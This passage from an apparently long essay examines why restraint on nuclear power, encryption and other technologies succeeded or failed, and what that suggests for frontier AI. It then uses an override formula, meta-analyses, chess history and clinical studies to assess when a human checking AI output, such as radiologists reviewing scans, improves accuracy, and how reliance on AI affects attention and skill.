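Compliance was easy to check, because nobody can hide a power station or run one for long without a licence, but the restraint was not permanent. According to Mondaq's *Rethinking Nuclear*, Belgium has repealed its 2003 phase-out law, and Denmark and Ireland are reconsidering their bans. The Brussels Times' *Belgium chairs European Nuclear Alliance* (2026) reports that by October 2026 Belgium was chairing a meeting of an alliance of 15 pro-nuclear EU states. Taiwan stopped its last reactor in 2025, and a majority of its voters chose on 28 November 2026 to scrap the phase-out policy, according to nuclear-news' *Taiwan votes to end ‘nuclear-free homeland’ policy* (2026). In December, Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) treated Germany as the main remaining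 question.

Countries had found nuclear power easy to refuse while gas was cheap, and they reversed course mainly because the alternatives got worse. Mondaq points to the loss of Russian gas in 2022 and the Hormuz crisis of 2026, which made imported fuel look risky, and to rising demand for steady electricity, partly from AI data centres. Business Standard's *Why countries are embracing nuclear power again, decades after Chernobyl* also cites climate targets and safer reactor designs.

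Italy's past restraint on nuclear power still slows its return to it. The government put a bill to parliament in 2026, but Magyar Nemzet's *Olaszország visszatér az atomenergiához, Svájc üzemidőt hosszabbít* (2026) explains that the law would have to rebuild a system of safety and waste rules before anyone could decide on a plant. Technologies also usually get cheaper as people make more of them, and AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* argues that by blocking nuclear plants, countries also blocked the experience that would have made later plants cheaper and safer.

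### Encryption, where restraint failed

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government treated strong encryption as a weapon because it worried that criminals and hostile states would use it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that arms-export rules held back its development and use by private companies until 1996. A company needed a licence to sell strong encryption abroad, so many sold foreign customers a deliberately weakened version. Companies lost sales, and those customers were less secure just as trade was moving onto the internet.

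US officials could inspect the encryption products that companies exported, but they could not check the code that individuals copied. In 1991, the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon reached users abroad. He later published its code as a book, because the export rules did not cover books. Sandberg says the export controls failed because code was easy to move and online trade was growing. The government took commercial encryption off its list of weapons in 1996 and dropped most of the remaining limits in 2000.

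Restraint can fail for heavy equipment as well as for software. England banned the export of industrial machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got both out, and Parliament repealed the bans in the 1840s. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) concludes that England failed to slow the spread of its technology meaningfully, and takes this as a warning about restricting anything with large economic gains. The biologists of 1974 and the Italian voters of 1987 were restraining themselves. The English bans and the encryption controls were instead meant to keep from foreigners a technology that each country's own citizens used, so the people they targeted had no reason to cooperate.

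### How much temptation was there?

Critics of the view that restraint is common reply that most of these technologies were easy to refuse. Hardly anyone wanted a clone, couples could test their embryos instead of editing them, and Germany could burn coal instead of using nuclear power. Only a few laboratories could do recombinant DNA experiments in 1974. AI Impacts concedes much of this. Its biggest doubt about its own cases is whether anyone in a position to act was tempted, since the benefits would have gone to society as a whole. Faster Covid vaccines would have saved many lives, but would not obviously have made Pfizer richer. According to a comment on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, AI is different because a company can train and release an AI system within a year and recover its costs a few years later.

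Weak demand, the critics' explanation, accounts for almost all of the restraint on cloning. It explains less about nuclear power, since France and Italy could buy similar reactors and both depended on imported fuel, yet France built dozens and Italy closed all it had. Low private gain can also result from restraint. American nuclear plants are unprofitable partly because of regulation, and a scientist who expects prison has little to gain from editing embryos. AI Impacts describes a similar loop in geoengineering, where opponents of experiments argue that nobody has shown the method to be safe, but the evidence is missing partly because opponents have blocked the experiments. The critics are right that strong demand makes restraint harder, but weak demand under a ban doesn't show how tempting the technology would have been without one.

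### The conditions for restraint, applied to AI

Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when the technology needs large, visible facilities, few people want it, and one authority decides and enforces. They tend to fail when people can develop it cheaply out of sight, the incentives are strong, and many parties are involved. The cases above suggest that it also helps if the people who must hold back share the fear of the technology and have a substitute for it. The table gives rough scores, in which "yes" favours restraint. The last two columns separate frontier AI, meaning the development of the most capable general-purpose models, from the everyday use of AI by people and firms.

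| Condition | Recombinant DNA | Cloning and gene editing | Nuclear power | Encryption | Frontier AI | Everyday AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible activity | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes, for now | No |
| Few actors | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, for now | No |
| Modest private gain | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Shared fear | Yes | Yes | In some countries | No | Partly | For some uses |
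| Available substitute | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |

Frontier AI best meets two of the conditions for restraint, visibility and a small number of actors. Barnett writes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. Few researchers can advance the frontier, and most development takes place in the United States and China. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, but these facts also suit opponents of a halt because they show how few companies a government would have to deal with.

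However, AI Impacts points out that a data centre training an AI model may be hard to tell apart from one updating a search engine. Detection also gets harder over time, because training needs fewer chips as methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today and a group could hide ten, the requirement would have to fall 10,000-fold before the group could train the model in secret. This would take a little over eight years at a factor of 3 a year, or a little over two at a factor of 60. A finished model is harder still to control, because a cluster of only a few chips can run it. Frontier AI therefore resembles nuclear power during training, but becomes more like encryption once someone has copied the model.

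Private gain is the strongest factor against restraint. Maas observes that past restraint was easier when a technology needed a long development programme with an uncertain payoff and nothing to sell along the way. AI companies can sell each model while they build the next. Fear of AI is more widespread than it was, and CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports calls for a slowdown from inside the industry. But Barnett expects companies to lobby against restraint, as they already do against regulation. Existing models could serve as substitutes if governments banned stronger ones, though they would satisfy most customers better than they would satisfy a company or an army that fears a rival's next model.

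Restraint on frontier AI may also have to be more complete than in the earlier cases. The risk from nuclear power grows roughly in proportion to the number of plants, so Italy reduced its own risk by closing its plants even though France kept building. The ban on heritable gene editing was still useful even though three edited children were born. If a single AI system could cause a global disaster, as AI Impacts notes, restraint as successful as that on nuclear power would not be enough. Partial restraint would still help with harms that grow with the number of systems in use, such as fraud.

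Everyday AI use would be hard to restrict because it is already common and nobody can see whether an office worker drafted a letter with a chatbot. Each user gains only a little, but gains it at once and needs nobody's permission. The substitute is to write the letter themselves, which most people have no reason to prefer. A general ban would probably fail, as the encryption controls did.

Restraint on particular uses is more promising, because an institution often controls access to the technology. Eisikovits (2024), in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, gives the example of American school districts that began to ban phones after years in which everyone had treated smartphones as unavoidable. Adults kept their phones, but in a classroom a teacher can see the device and one authority sets the rule. Sandberg describes a similar method for online gambling. A 2006 US law stopped banks and card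 companies from processing payments to gambling sites, which prevented a large American market from growing even though determined players could get round the law.

Limits on AI are easier to enforce in hospitals and classrooms than in offices. A regulator can't tell whether a radiologist privately asked a chatbot about a scan, but it can check that a doctor signed every report, and withdraw a licence if nobody did. Requiring a signature could keep hospitals from handing scan reading over to AI entirely, even if every doctor used AI.

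## Whether a human check helps when the machine is better

A rule that a doctor must sign every scan report keeps a person involved, but it doesn't guarantee better readings. The doctor can catch the machine's mistakes, but she can also replace its right answers with wrong ones. As the machine improves, she has fewer mistakes to catch and more right answers that she could wrongly change. A check that once helped can therefore start to make the readings worse, even if the doctor's skill hasn't changed.

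### When an override helps

Suppose an AI system reads each scan as showing cancer or not, and a radiologist may override it. Three numbers determine how often the final reading is right:

- a is the share of scans that the AI reads correctly.
- o is the share of those correct readings that she wrongly overrides.
- c is the share of the AI's wrong readings that she corrects.

The final reading is right if the AI was right and she left it alone, or if the AI was wrong and she corrected it. Their joint accuracy is therefore

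a(1 − o) + (1 − a)c

The AI alone would score a. Her check improves on that only if she makes more corrections than wrong overrides, so that (1 − a)c is greater than ao. Rearranged, the condition is

c/o > a/(1 − a)

Suppose an AI reads 90% of scans correctly, and a doctor who checks its readings overrides 10% of the correct ones and corrects 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 scans, the AI reads 900 correctly, and she changes 90 of those to wrong readings. It misreads 100, and she corrects 30. The hospital ends up with 840 correct readings, or 84%, compared with 90% from the AI alone. She has some ability to tell good readings from bad, since she is three times as likely to override a wrong one as a right one, but she would have to be more than nine times as likely for her checks to improve on this AI's accuracy.

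The same radiologist would have a different effect on other machines:

| AI alone (a) | Ratio c/o she must exceed | AI with her check | Effect of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 72.0% | +2.0 points |
| 90% | 9 | 84.0% | −6.0 points |
| 95% | 19 | 87.0% | −8.0 points |
| 99% | 99 | 89.4% | −9.6 points |

When an AI reads 99% of scans correctly, a radiologist who caught all its errors would still lower the overall accuracy if she wrongly overrode more than about 1% of its correct readings.

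The condition holds when more than half of the overrides are right, so a hospital can test it without knowing any of the three numbers. In the example, only 30 of the 120 overrides are right. If the radiologist ignores the machine and always enters her own reading, the formula gives a joint accuracy equal to her own. A radiologist who is less accurate than the AI therefore can't help by insisting on her view every time they disagree, and has to know which disagreements to insist on.

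The calculation ignores the time she spends checking. It also assumes that every error does the same harm and that o and c stay the same as the machine improves. The last assumption is the least realistic. A better machine may make only subtle mistakes, which would lower c, or only bizarre ones that anybody would notice, which would raise it. Doctors may also override less once they learn that the machine is usually right. The table therefore shows only what happens if the machine improves and the checker doesn't change. We would need experiments to learn how real checkers behave.

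### What the experiments found

Augmentation means that a person working with AI does better than the person alone. Synergy is a stricter standard, which requires the pair to do better than both the person alone and the AI alone. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, writes P for performance, H for the human and A for the AI, and measures the two as

augmentation = P(H + A) − P(H)

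synergy = P(H + A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

If the radiologist scores 80% without the AI, the 84% in the example is an augmentation of 4 points and a synergy of minus 6. The company selling the system can truthfully advertise the 4-point augmentation, but a hospital deciding whether to keep the human check needs to know that the synergy is negative.

The broadest recent evidence comes from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis, or statistical pooling of many experiments, that AI agents update automatically. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the human-AI pairs did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35).

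Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary within the groups. It includes a small correction for experiments with few participants. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, a g of 0.53 means a gain of about 5 points, and −0.35 means a loss of 3.5. Researchers can use this common scale to pool results on accuracy, speed and writing quality, but a gain in speed may matter less to a patient than a gain in accuracy with the same g.

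The negative result rests on much less evidence than the positive one, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. Only 171 of the effect sizes, from 54 experiments, measure synergy. Without eight outlying experiments, the loss shrinks to −0.20 but remains statistically significant. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the pairs, because in a small experiment the better of two scores is often better partly by luck, which sets the standard a little too high. The gain of 0.53 may be overstated, because benefits were larger in smaller experiments.

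Results also varied greatly between experiments. The share of the variation that reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, known as I², was about 93% for augmentation and 94% for synergy. The average result is therefore a poor forecast for any single hospital.

The meta-analysis is an example of delegated work with a light human check. AI agents collected 15,495 records, chose which papers to include and extracted the numbers. An agent built on another company's model then re-examined a sample of 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions at the first screening and 83% of those after full reading, and found no wrong figures among the extracted results. Vaccaro and colleagues also checked 30 papers per stage themselves, which they call a sanity check. They warn that models from different companies may make similar errors. They included only peer-reviewed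 papers, and peer review is slow, so many of the experiments probably used weaker models than those on sale in late 2026.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), by the same researchers, reported a similar pattern in older systems. It pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, most of which predate generative AI, that tested the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the pair did better than the person alone (augmentation, g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (synergy, g = −0.23). Synergy depended heavily on who was better alone. The pair outperformed both when the person was better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

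One set of experiments in that collection shows how this can happen. In two tasks, people received advice from an AI that was right 73% of the time, so to beat the AI alone they needed a ratio of c to o above 2.7 in both. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which means they corrected at least 63% of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer, which would make people worst at checking the AI on the tasks where they most need its help.

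The 2026 analysis again found that AI helped people most where it was the stronger of the two, but it doesn't report whether synergy also depended on who was stronger. The 2024 analysis had found losses when people and AI made decisions together and small average gains when they created content together, though the gains could have been due to chance. The 2026 analysis reports only that AI's lead over people was larger on decisions than on creative work. In 2024, neither explanations from the AI nor dividing the work between person and machine made a detectable difference. In 2026, explanations were associated with greater augmentation, and dividing the work was associated with both greater augmentation and greater synergy. All these 2026 comparisons are exploratory. The researchers tested many factors without adjusting for the number of tests, so some of the apparent effects may be due to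 chance.

### Why people override at the wrong times

Psychologists have found that people distrust algorithms in some situations and prefer them in others. In experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published in 2015, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. People also lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

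Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite tendency in 2019 and called it algorithm appreciation. Participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise their estimate. They moved further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from people. The preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made their estimates less accurate.

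The two findings are compatible, because people became averse to an algorithm after seeing it err, while most of Logg's participants had seen no errors. A radiologist might trust a new system too much in its first month and too little after she sees it miss a tumour. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration, lists both aversion to algorithms and bias towards them among the reasons that people paired with AI do badly at judgement tasks.

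Changing how much people trust the machine isn't enough to make their checks useful. Aversion raises both o and c, because a doctor who overrides more often spoils more right answers and also corrects more wrong ones. Appreciation lowers both, as does automation bias, the tendency to accept a recommendation without enough checking. If the radiologist in the first example overrode half as often, with o at 0.05 and c at 0.15, joint accuracy would rise from 84% to 87%. That is still below the AI's 90%, because the ratio of c to o is still three. At that ratio, accuracy is highest with no overrides. She can raise the ratio by overriding only when she is very sure, provided she is right more often when she feels sure.

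Experts find it hard to combine an AI's predictions with their own information. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that varied what professional radiologists could see. Seeing the AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, while seeing contextual information about the patient did. The radiologists gave too little weight to the AI's predictions and treated them as independent of their own information.

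To see why the second mistake matters, suppose that a radiologist starts from even odds of a tumour and, after reading the scan, puts them at 4 to 1. The AI does the same. If the two estimates rested on independent evidence, she could multiply them to get odds of 16 to 1. But if she and the AI are both reacting to the same grey patch, the AI's estimate adds almost no new information, and the odds are still close to 4 to 1.

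The radiologists' contextual information is also the best argument for keeping them involved. If a doctor knows that a patient broke a rib last year and the AI lacks that information, she may be able to explain a shadow that the AI misreads. Agarwal and colleagues therefore don't conclude that AI should read every scan. In an earlier version of the study, they concluded that unless radiologists can correct their mistakes in using the AI, hospitals should give each case to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by AI.

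Evidence from clinics also shows that better information doesn't always produce better care. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2023 randomised trial in which AI meant to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies did not increase the number they detected in ordinary practice.

Defenders of human checks can answer that most experiments give people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined all 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants were right. Average synergy was −0.17 without feedback and 0.12 with it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers, with synergy of −0.31 without feedback and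 0.30 with it.

A plausible reason explanations often disappoint is that a doctor who never learns the outcome can't tell a good explanation from a merely fluent one. But only ten of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback, and none varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the experiments may explain the result. Learning also won't necessarily make the doctor a better checker. In three experiments with data on each case, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to follow the better-performing AI when they had useful information about it. A doctor who fully learned to do this would stop overriding the AI, so her check would no longer cause harm or serve a purpose.

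### How chess players lost their advantage over engines

Chess has the longest record of people working with a machine that was already better than they were and kept improving. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The next year, Kasparov played a match in León, Spain, in which both players could consult a computer. In this "advanced chess", the engine (the program that analyses positions) was meant to do the calculating while the person planned.

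In chess, adding a person to a stronger engine helped for some years. Eight "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008 admitted people, engines and teams of both, known as centaurs. According to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), centaurs consistently took first place, although the engines were already superhuman. This is an exception to the pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis, where adding a person to a stronger AI usually made the result worse.

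The likely explanation is that successful players seldom overrode the engines with moves of their own. According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), a team ran several programs, and the person decided which to follow when they disagreed. When the programs agreed, the person accepted their move, which kept wrong overrides rare. *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) supports this explanation. It compared the same people in ordinary chess, centaur chess and tournaments where engines played alone after people had selected and tuned them. Skill at ordinary chess no longer predicted results once engines were involved. Results depended instead on skill at working with the engines, which was unrelated, or even negatively related, to ordinary chess skill.

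The centaurs' advantage may have been smaller than their tournament victories suggest. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a later engine to judge games by freestyle teams and by computers from the same years. The teams produced 85 of the 100 performances with the highest share of moves matching the engine's choice, but their average error was slightly larger than the computers'.

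No single match marks the end of the human advantage, and the large freestyle series stopped in 2008, too early to show it. Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use engines, gives better evidence. In 2018, ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* still described research into openings as a collaboration between people and engines. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world correspondence championship, gives an example in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* from the year before. He had prepared a surprising twelfth move that at first seems to lose a piece. Engines missed its strength unless they searched deeply, and he won the game.

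In about 2023, Edwards wrote that neural-network engines had changed this within two years, and that strong correspondence events now regularly finished without a single win. He won the world title with only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. The Marginal Revolution post, from February 2024, goes further and says that engines had "for years" been too strong for centaur play to make sense.

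The human advantage therefore seems to have faded between the late 2010s and the early 2020s, at least in correspondence chess. Judging by the override formula, people probably now make engines play worse, but a run of draws doesn't prove it. Draws show that players can no longer gain an advantage over each other, but they also hide small improvements and small mistakes. A fair test would need many games between the best engines playing alone and teams of people using those same engines.

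*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* suggests that as machines improve, people stop choosing moves and start choosing engines, setting goals and handling exceptions. This has happened in chess, but the new role didn't last either. Researchers at Google DeepMind combined up to ten versions of the engine AlphaZero, each trained for a different strategy, and the combination played better than AlphaZero alone. A program decided which version to follow, a job people had done before.

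### What accuracy leaves out

People may disagree about what counts as a good outcome in medicine, whereas in chess the aim is to win and everyone can see who did. An AI system can find a slow-growing tumour in a 90-year-old woman who would rather not have treatment. Her doctor improves the decision by asking what she wants, even though the AI's finding was correct. King (2026) makes a similar point about research in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*. He thinks people are still better at identifying which questions are important and not just tractable. The override formula applies only when everyone agrees on what the right answer is, so it gives no reason to remove people from choices about goals.

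Patients and courts also want someone to answer for a decision. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) accept that augmentation can be the right standard where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. But a hospital can make a doctor responsible for choosing the system, watching its error rate and switching it off, without inviting her to override every reading. It is fair to hold her responsible for individual readings only if she has a real chance to improve them. If most of her overrides are wrong, requiring her to sign off on each reading gives the patient someone to blame without improving the care.

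Some errors are also much worse than others. Suppose that each correction prevents v times as much harm as each wrong override causes. The check is then worth having if

c/o > a/((1 − a)v)

With an AI that is 99% accurate and a radiologist whose ratio is three, v must be above 33. It could easily be that high when she questions an all-clear, since a wrong override means another scan for the patient and a correction may save the patient's life. It would be far lower when she cancels an alarm, because a wrong override could then mean a missed tumour. A hospital could therefore let a single radiologist order a follow-up against the machine's advice, but require a second opinion before she dismisses its warning. This would still lower overall accuracy and send more healthy patients for scans, so the hospital would have to decide how many extra scans one early diagnosis is worth.

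The strongest argument for a human check is that the machine's average accuracy may not apply to the case at hand. For example, an AI might read 10,000 scans, of which 9,800 resemble those it learned from and 200 come from an unfamiliar kind of patient. It is 99% accurate on the familiar scans and 60% accurate on the unfamiliar ones. The radiologist again overrides 10% of the right readings and corrects 30% of the wrong ones.

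| Rule | Correct readings out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| No check | 9,822 |
| Check every scan | 8,893 |
| Check only unfamiliar scans | 9,834 |

For the unfamiliar scans, the ratio she must exceed falls from 99 to 1.5, so the same radiologist improves results on these scans even though she worsens them on the rest. The gain is only 12 scans, but they come from the patients for whom the machine is least accurate. A hospital that looked only at the 98% average might never notice these patients.

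It is hard to know which cases are unfamiliar to a machine. Its own confidence may be a poor guide. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models usually put their confidence at 80 to 100%, whether or not they were right. Newer models may do better, but a hospital should test this before relying on a model's stated confidence. The hospital can also sort cases by facts that don't depend on the model, such as whether the patient is a child or the image comes from a new type of scanner.

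### Dividing the work

Checking only the unfamiliar scans is one way to divide the work. An organisation can also give a person and a machine different cases, or different parts of the same case, instead of having both judge the same case and then settle their disagreement. The doctor then no longer has to decide when to override the machine. Somebody still has to decide how to divide the work, but can do so once, using records of whether the person or the machine does better on each kind of case.

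The evidence that dividing work between people and AI helps has grown but is still thin. In the 2024 meta-analysis, only three experiments assigned separate subtasks to people and AI in advance. Their average synergy was 0.22, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true figure could be clearly negative. In AutoAnalysis, experiments with some division of labour had significantly greater synergy than the others. Those experiments may also have differed in other ways, such as using tasks that are easy to split, so the result doesn't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

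The Radiology Business article *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* reports a commentary in which the cardiologist Eric Topol and the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar argue that radiologists and AI should take on different tasks instead of competing over the same ones. Rajpurkar also worked on the radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, so the commentary and the experiment are not independent endorsements.

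The best clinical evidence comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Researchers in the MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to that procedure or to one in which AI gave each mammogram a risk score. In the AI group, two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest scores and one read the rest. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and about the same proportion of false alarms.

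In MASAI, the AI determined how much human attention each woman received, but it also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the trial was not a pure test of dividing the work. It shows augmentation but can't show synergy, because it didn't test the AI alone. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so a hospital that wanted to stop reading the low-risk ones would need a further trial comparing the AI's all-clears with and without a radiologist's reading.

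Combining separate judgements by formula is another way to avoid the override problem. The person and the AI each answer without seeing the other's answer, and a statistical rule weights the two by their past accuracy. Berger and colleagues say that synergy is well documented when researchers combine independent judgements. The method suits decisions with a few fixed options and plenty of past results, such as reading scans. It is harder to apply to a legal brief or a software project, where the two answers may have nothing in common to average. It also doesn't save labour, which is often the reason for buying the machine, because a person must still do the whole task.

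## What regular reliance does to attention and skill

All of these arrangements assume that the radiologist stays as good as she was when the hospital measured her. After years of work beside a reliable system, she may stop looking closely because the system is nearly always right, which is called automation bias. She may also lose the ability to read scans unaided because she no longer practises, which is called deskilling. Either way, she no longer catches the system's rare errors. She can start looking closely again right away, but regaining a lost skill may take months of retraining.

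### Hard cases and no practice

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described both problems among operators of industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), decades before hospitals had AI. Engineers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operators, who must also watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires more skill than usual, but the operators have become less skilled because they have spent months watching the machine instead of doing the work themselves.

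A practised operator changes the state of a plant smoothly, with few actions, while one who is out of practice overshoots and then corrects himself. He can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from his own last action, and he doesn't know what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an operator responding to an alarm may have to act at once.

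Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

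Air France Flight 447 shows how badly a sudden takeover from an autopilot can go. On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit and two copilots were at the controls, according to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). The *Final Report* (2012) by BEA, the French air-accident investigators, describes what happened next. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the speed readings disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots then made control inputs that destabilised the aircraft. They did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it, and they were slow to see that they had left their flight path. The aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift, and hit the ocean less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected,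 killing everyone on board.

The accident fits Bainbridge's account of takeovers, but it is weak evidence of deskilling in the strict sense, because the pilots may never have had the skill they needed. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* lists among the causes a lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. Airbus and Air France also knew that the probes could ice up and had begun to address the problem, but not yet on this aircraft. The European regulator had decided not to make the change compulsory.

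A simulator experiment gives a better idea of which skills fade. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues reported on 16 airline pilots who flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised it. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. If thinking skills also fade more than manual ones in other work, people who delegate to AI have more reason to worry than pilots do, because they mostly delegate thinking.

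### Why people stop checking

A reliable system makes checking feel pointless. Suppose a radiologist takes two minutes to check each of the machine's readings and catches every error when she does. If the machine is wrong on one scan in 10, she finds an error every 20 minutes of checking, on average. If it is wrong on one in 1,000, she finds one every 33 hours, and she has about a 60% chance of seeing no errors in her first 500 scans. Almost every check turns up nothing, so she comes to see checking as a waste of time.

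People may also skip the check with a system that hasn't earned their trust. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. (One puzzle of this kind asks how long 100 machines take to make 100 parts if 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5. The obvious answer is 100 minutes, but the right one is 5.) Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly.

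People without the chatbot got about 46% of the puzzles right, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. People with access to it got 71% right when its answer was correct and 31% when it was wrong. In the first experiment, those who consulted it followed its correct answers more than 90% of the time and its wrong ones about 80% of the time, so they were only slightly able to tell good answers from bad. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it was wrong.

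These results are less damning than they look. If r is the share of the chatbot's answers that are correct, a person with access to it can expect to score, in per cent,

31r₀ + 71r, where r₀ = 1 − r

which is the same as 31 + 40r. That beats the 46% people managed alone whenever r is above 0.375. Even with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, people would average 51%. The calculation assumes that they would follow a better or worse chatbot equally often, but it supports a concession that Shaw and Nave make themselves. They write that surrender is "not inherently irrational", as *Research finds AI users scarily willing to surrender their cognition to LLMs* (2026) reports, because a statistically better system could plausibly give better results.

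The main weakness of the experiments is the chatbot's artificial error rate, since few people would keep using a product that got half their questions wrong. The puzzles were also short and little depended on them, whereas a doctor's decisions affect a patient. The experiments show that people often accept an answer without testing it, but not how months of good answers change their habits. The rise in confidence is the more troubling result, because people who feel equally sure of good and bad answers don't know when to check.

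### Experienced doctors with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems that mark suspicious spots on the screen raised this rate by about 8 percentage points in a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined how the rate changed when doctors used to such a system worked without it.

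Four Polish centres introduced the AI in late 2021, then used it on some dates and not on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 examinations from the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The same 19 doctors, who averaged almost 28 years' experience, worked in both periods. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and a drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

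The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have hurried because they were busier. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study doesn't report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which can strongly affect how many growths they find.

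The examinations done with AI give another reason for doubt, because their detection rate was 25.3%, lower than the same doctors had achieved without AI before it arrived. Either the doctors had become so much worse in three months that the AI couldn't make up the difference, or the later patients and working conditions made adenomas harder to find. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation. They suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made worse. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without looking at how each trial worked. The change in patients and workload fits the figures at least as well. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed the same.

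Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues doubt that such experienced doctors' skills would change much over a few months. They suspect instead that the doctors had become less motivated and less focused when working without AI, and they cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when the AI was on. That would be automation bias persisting when the AI is off. Reminders and feedback might then fix it without retraining.

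A longer study found no decline. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura and colleagues (2025) followed one centre from 2021 to 2023, with AI in half of its examination rooms. They compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a "reassuring signal".

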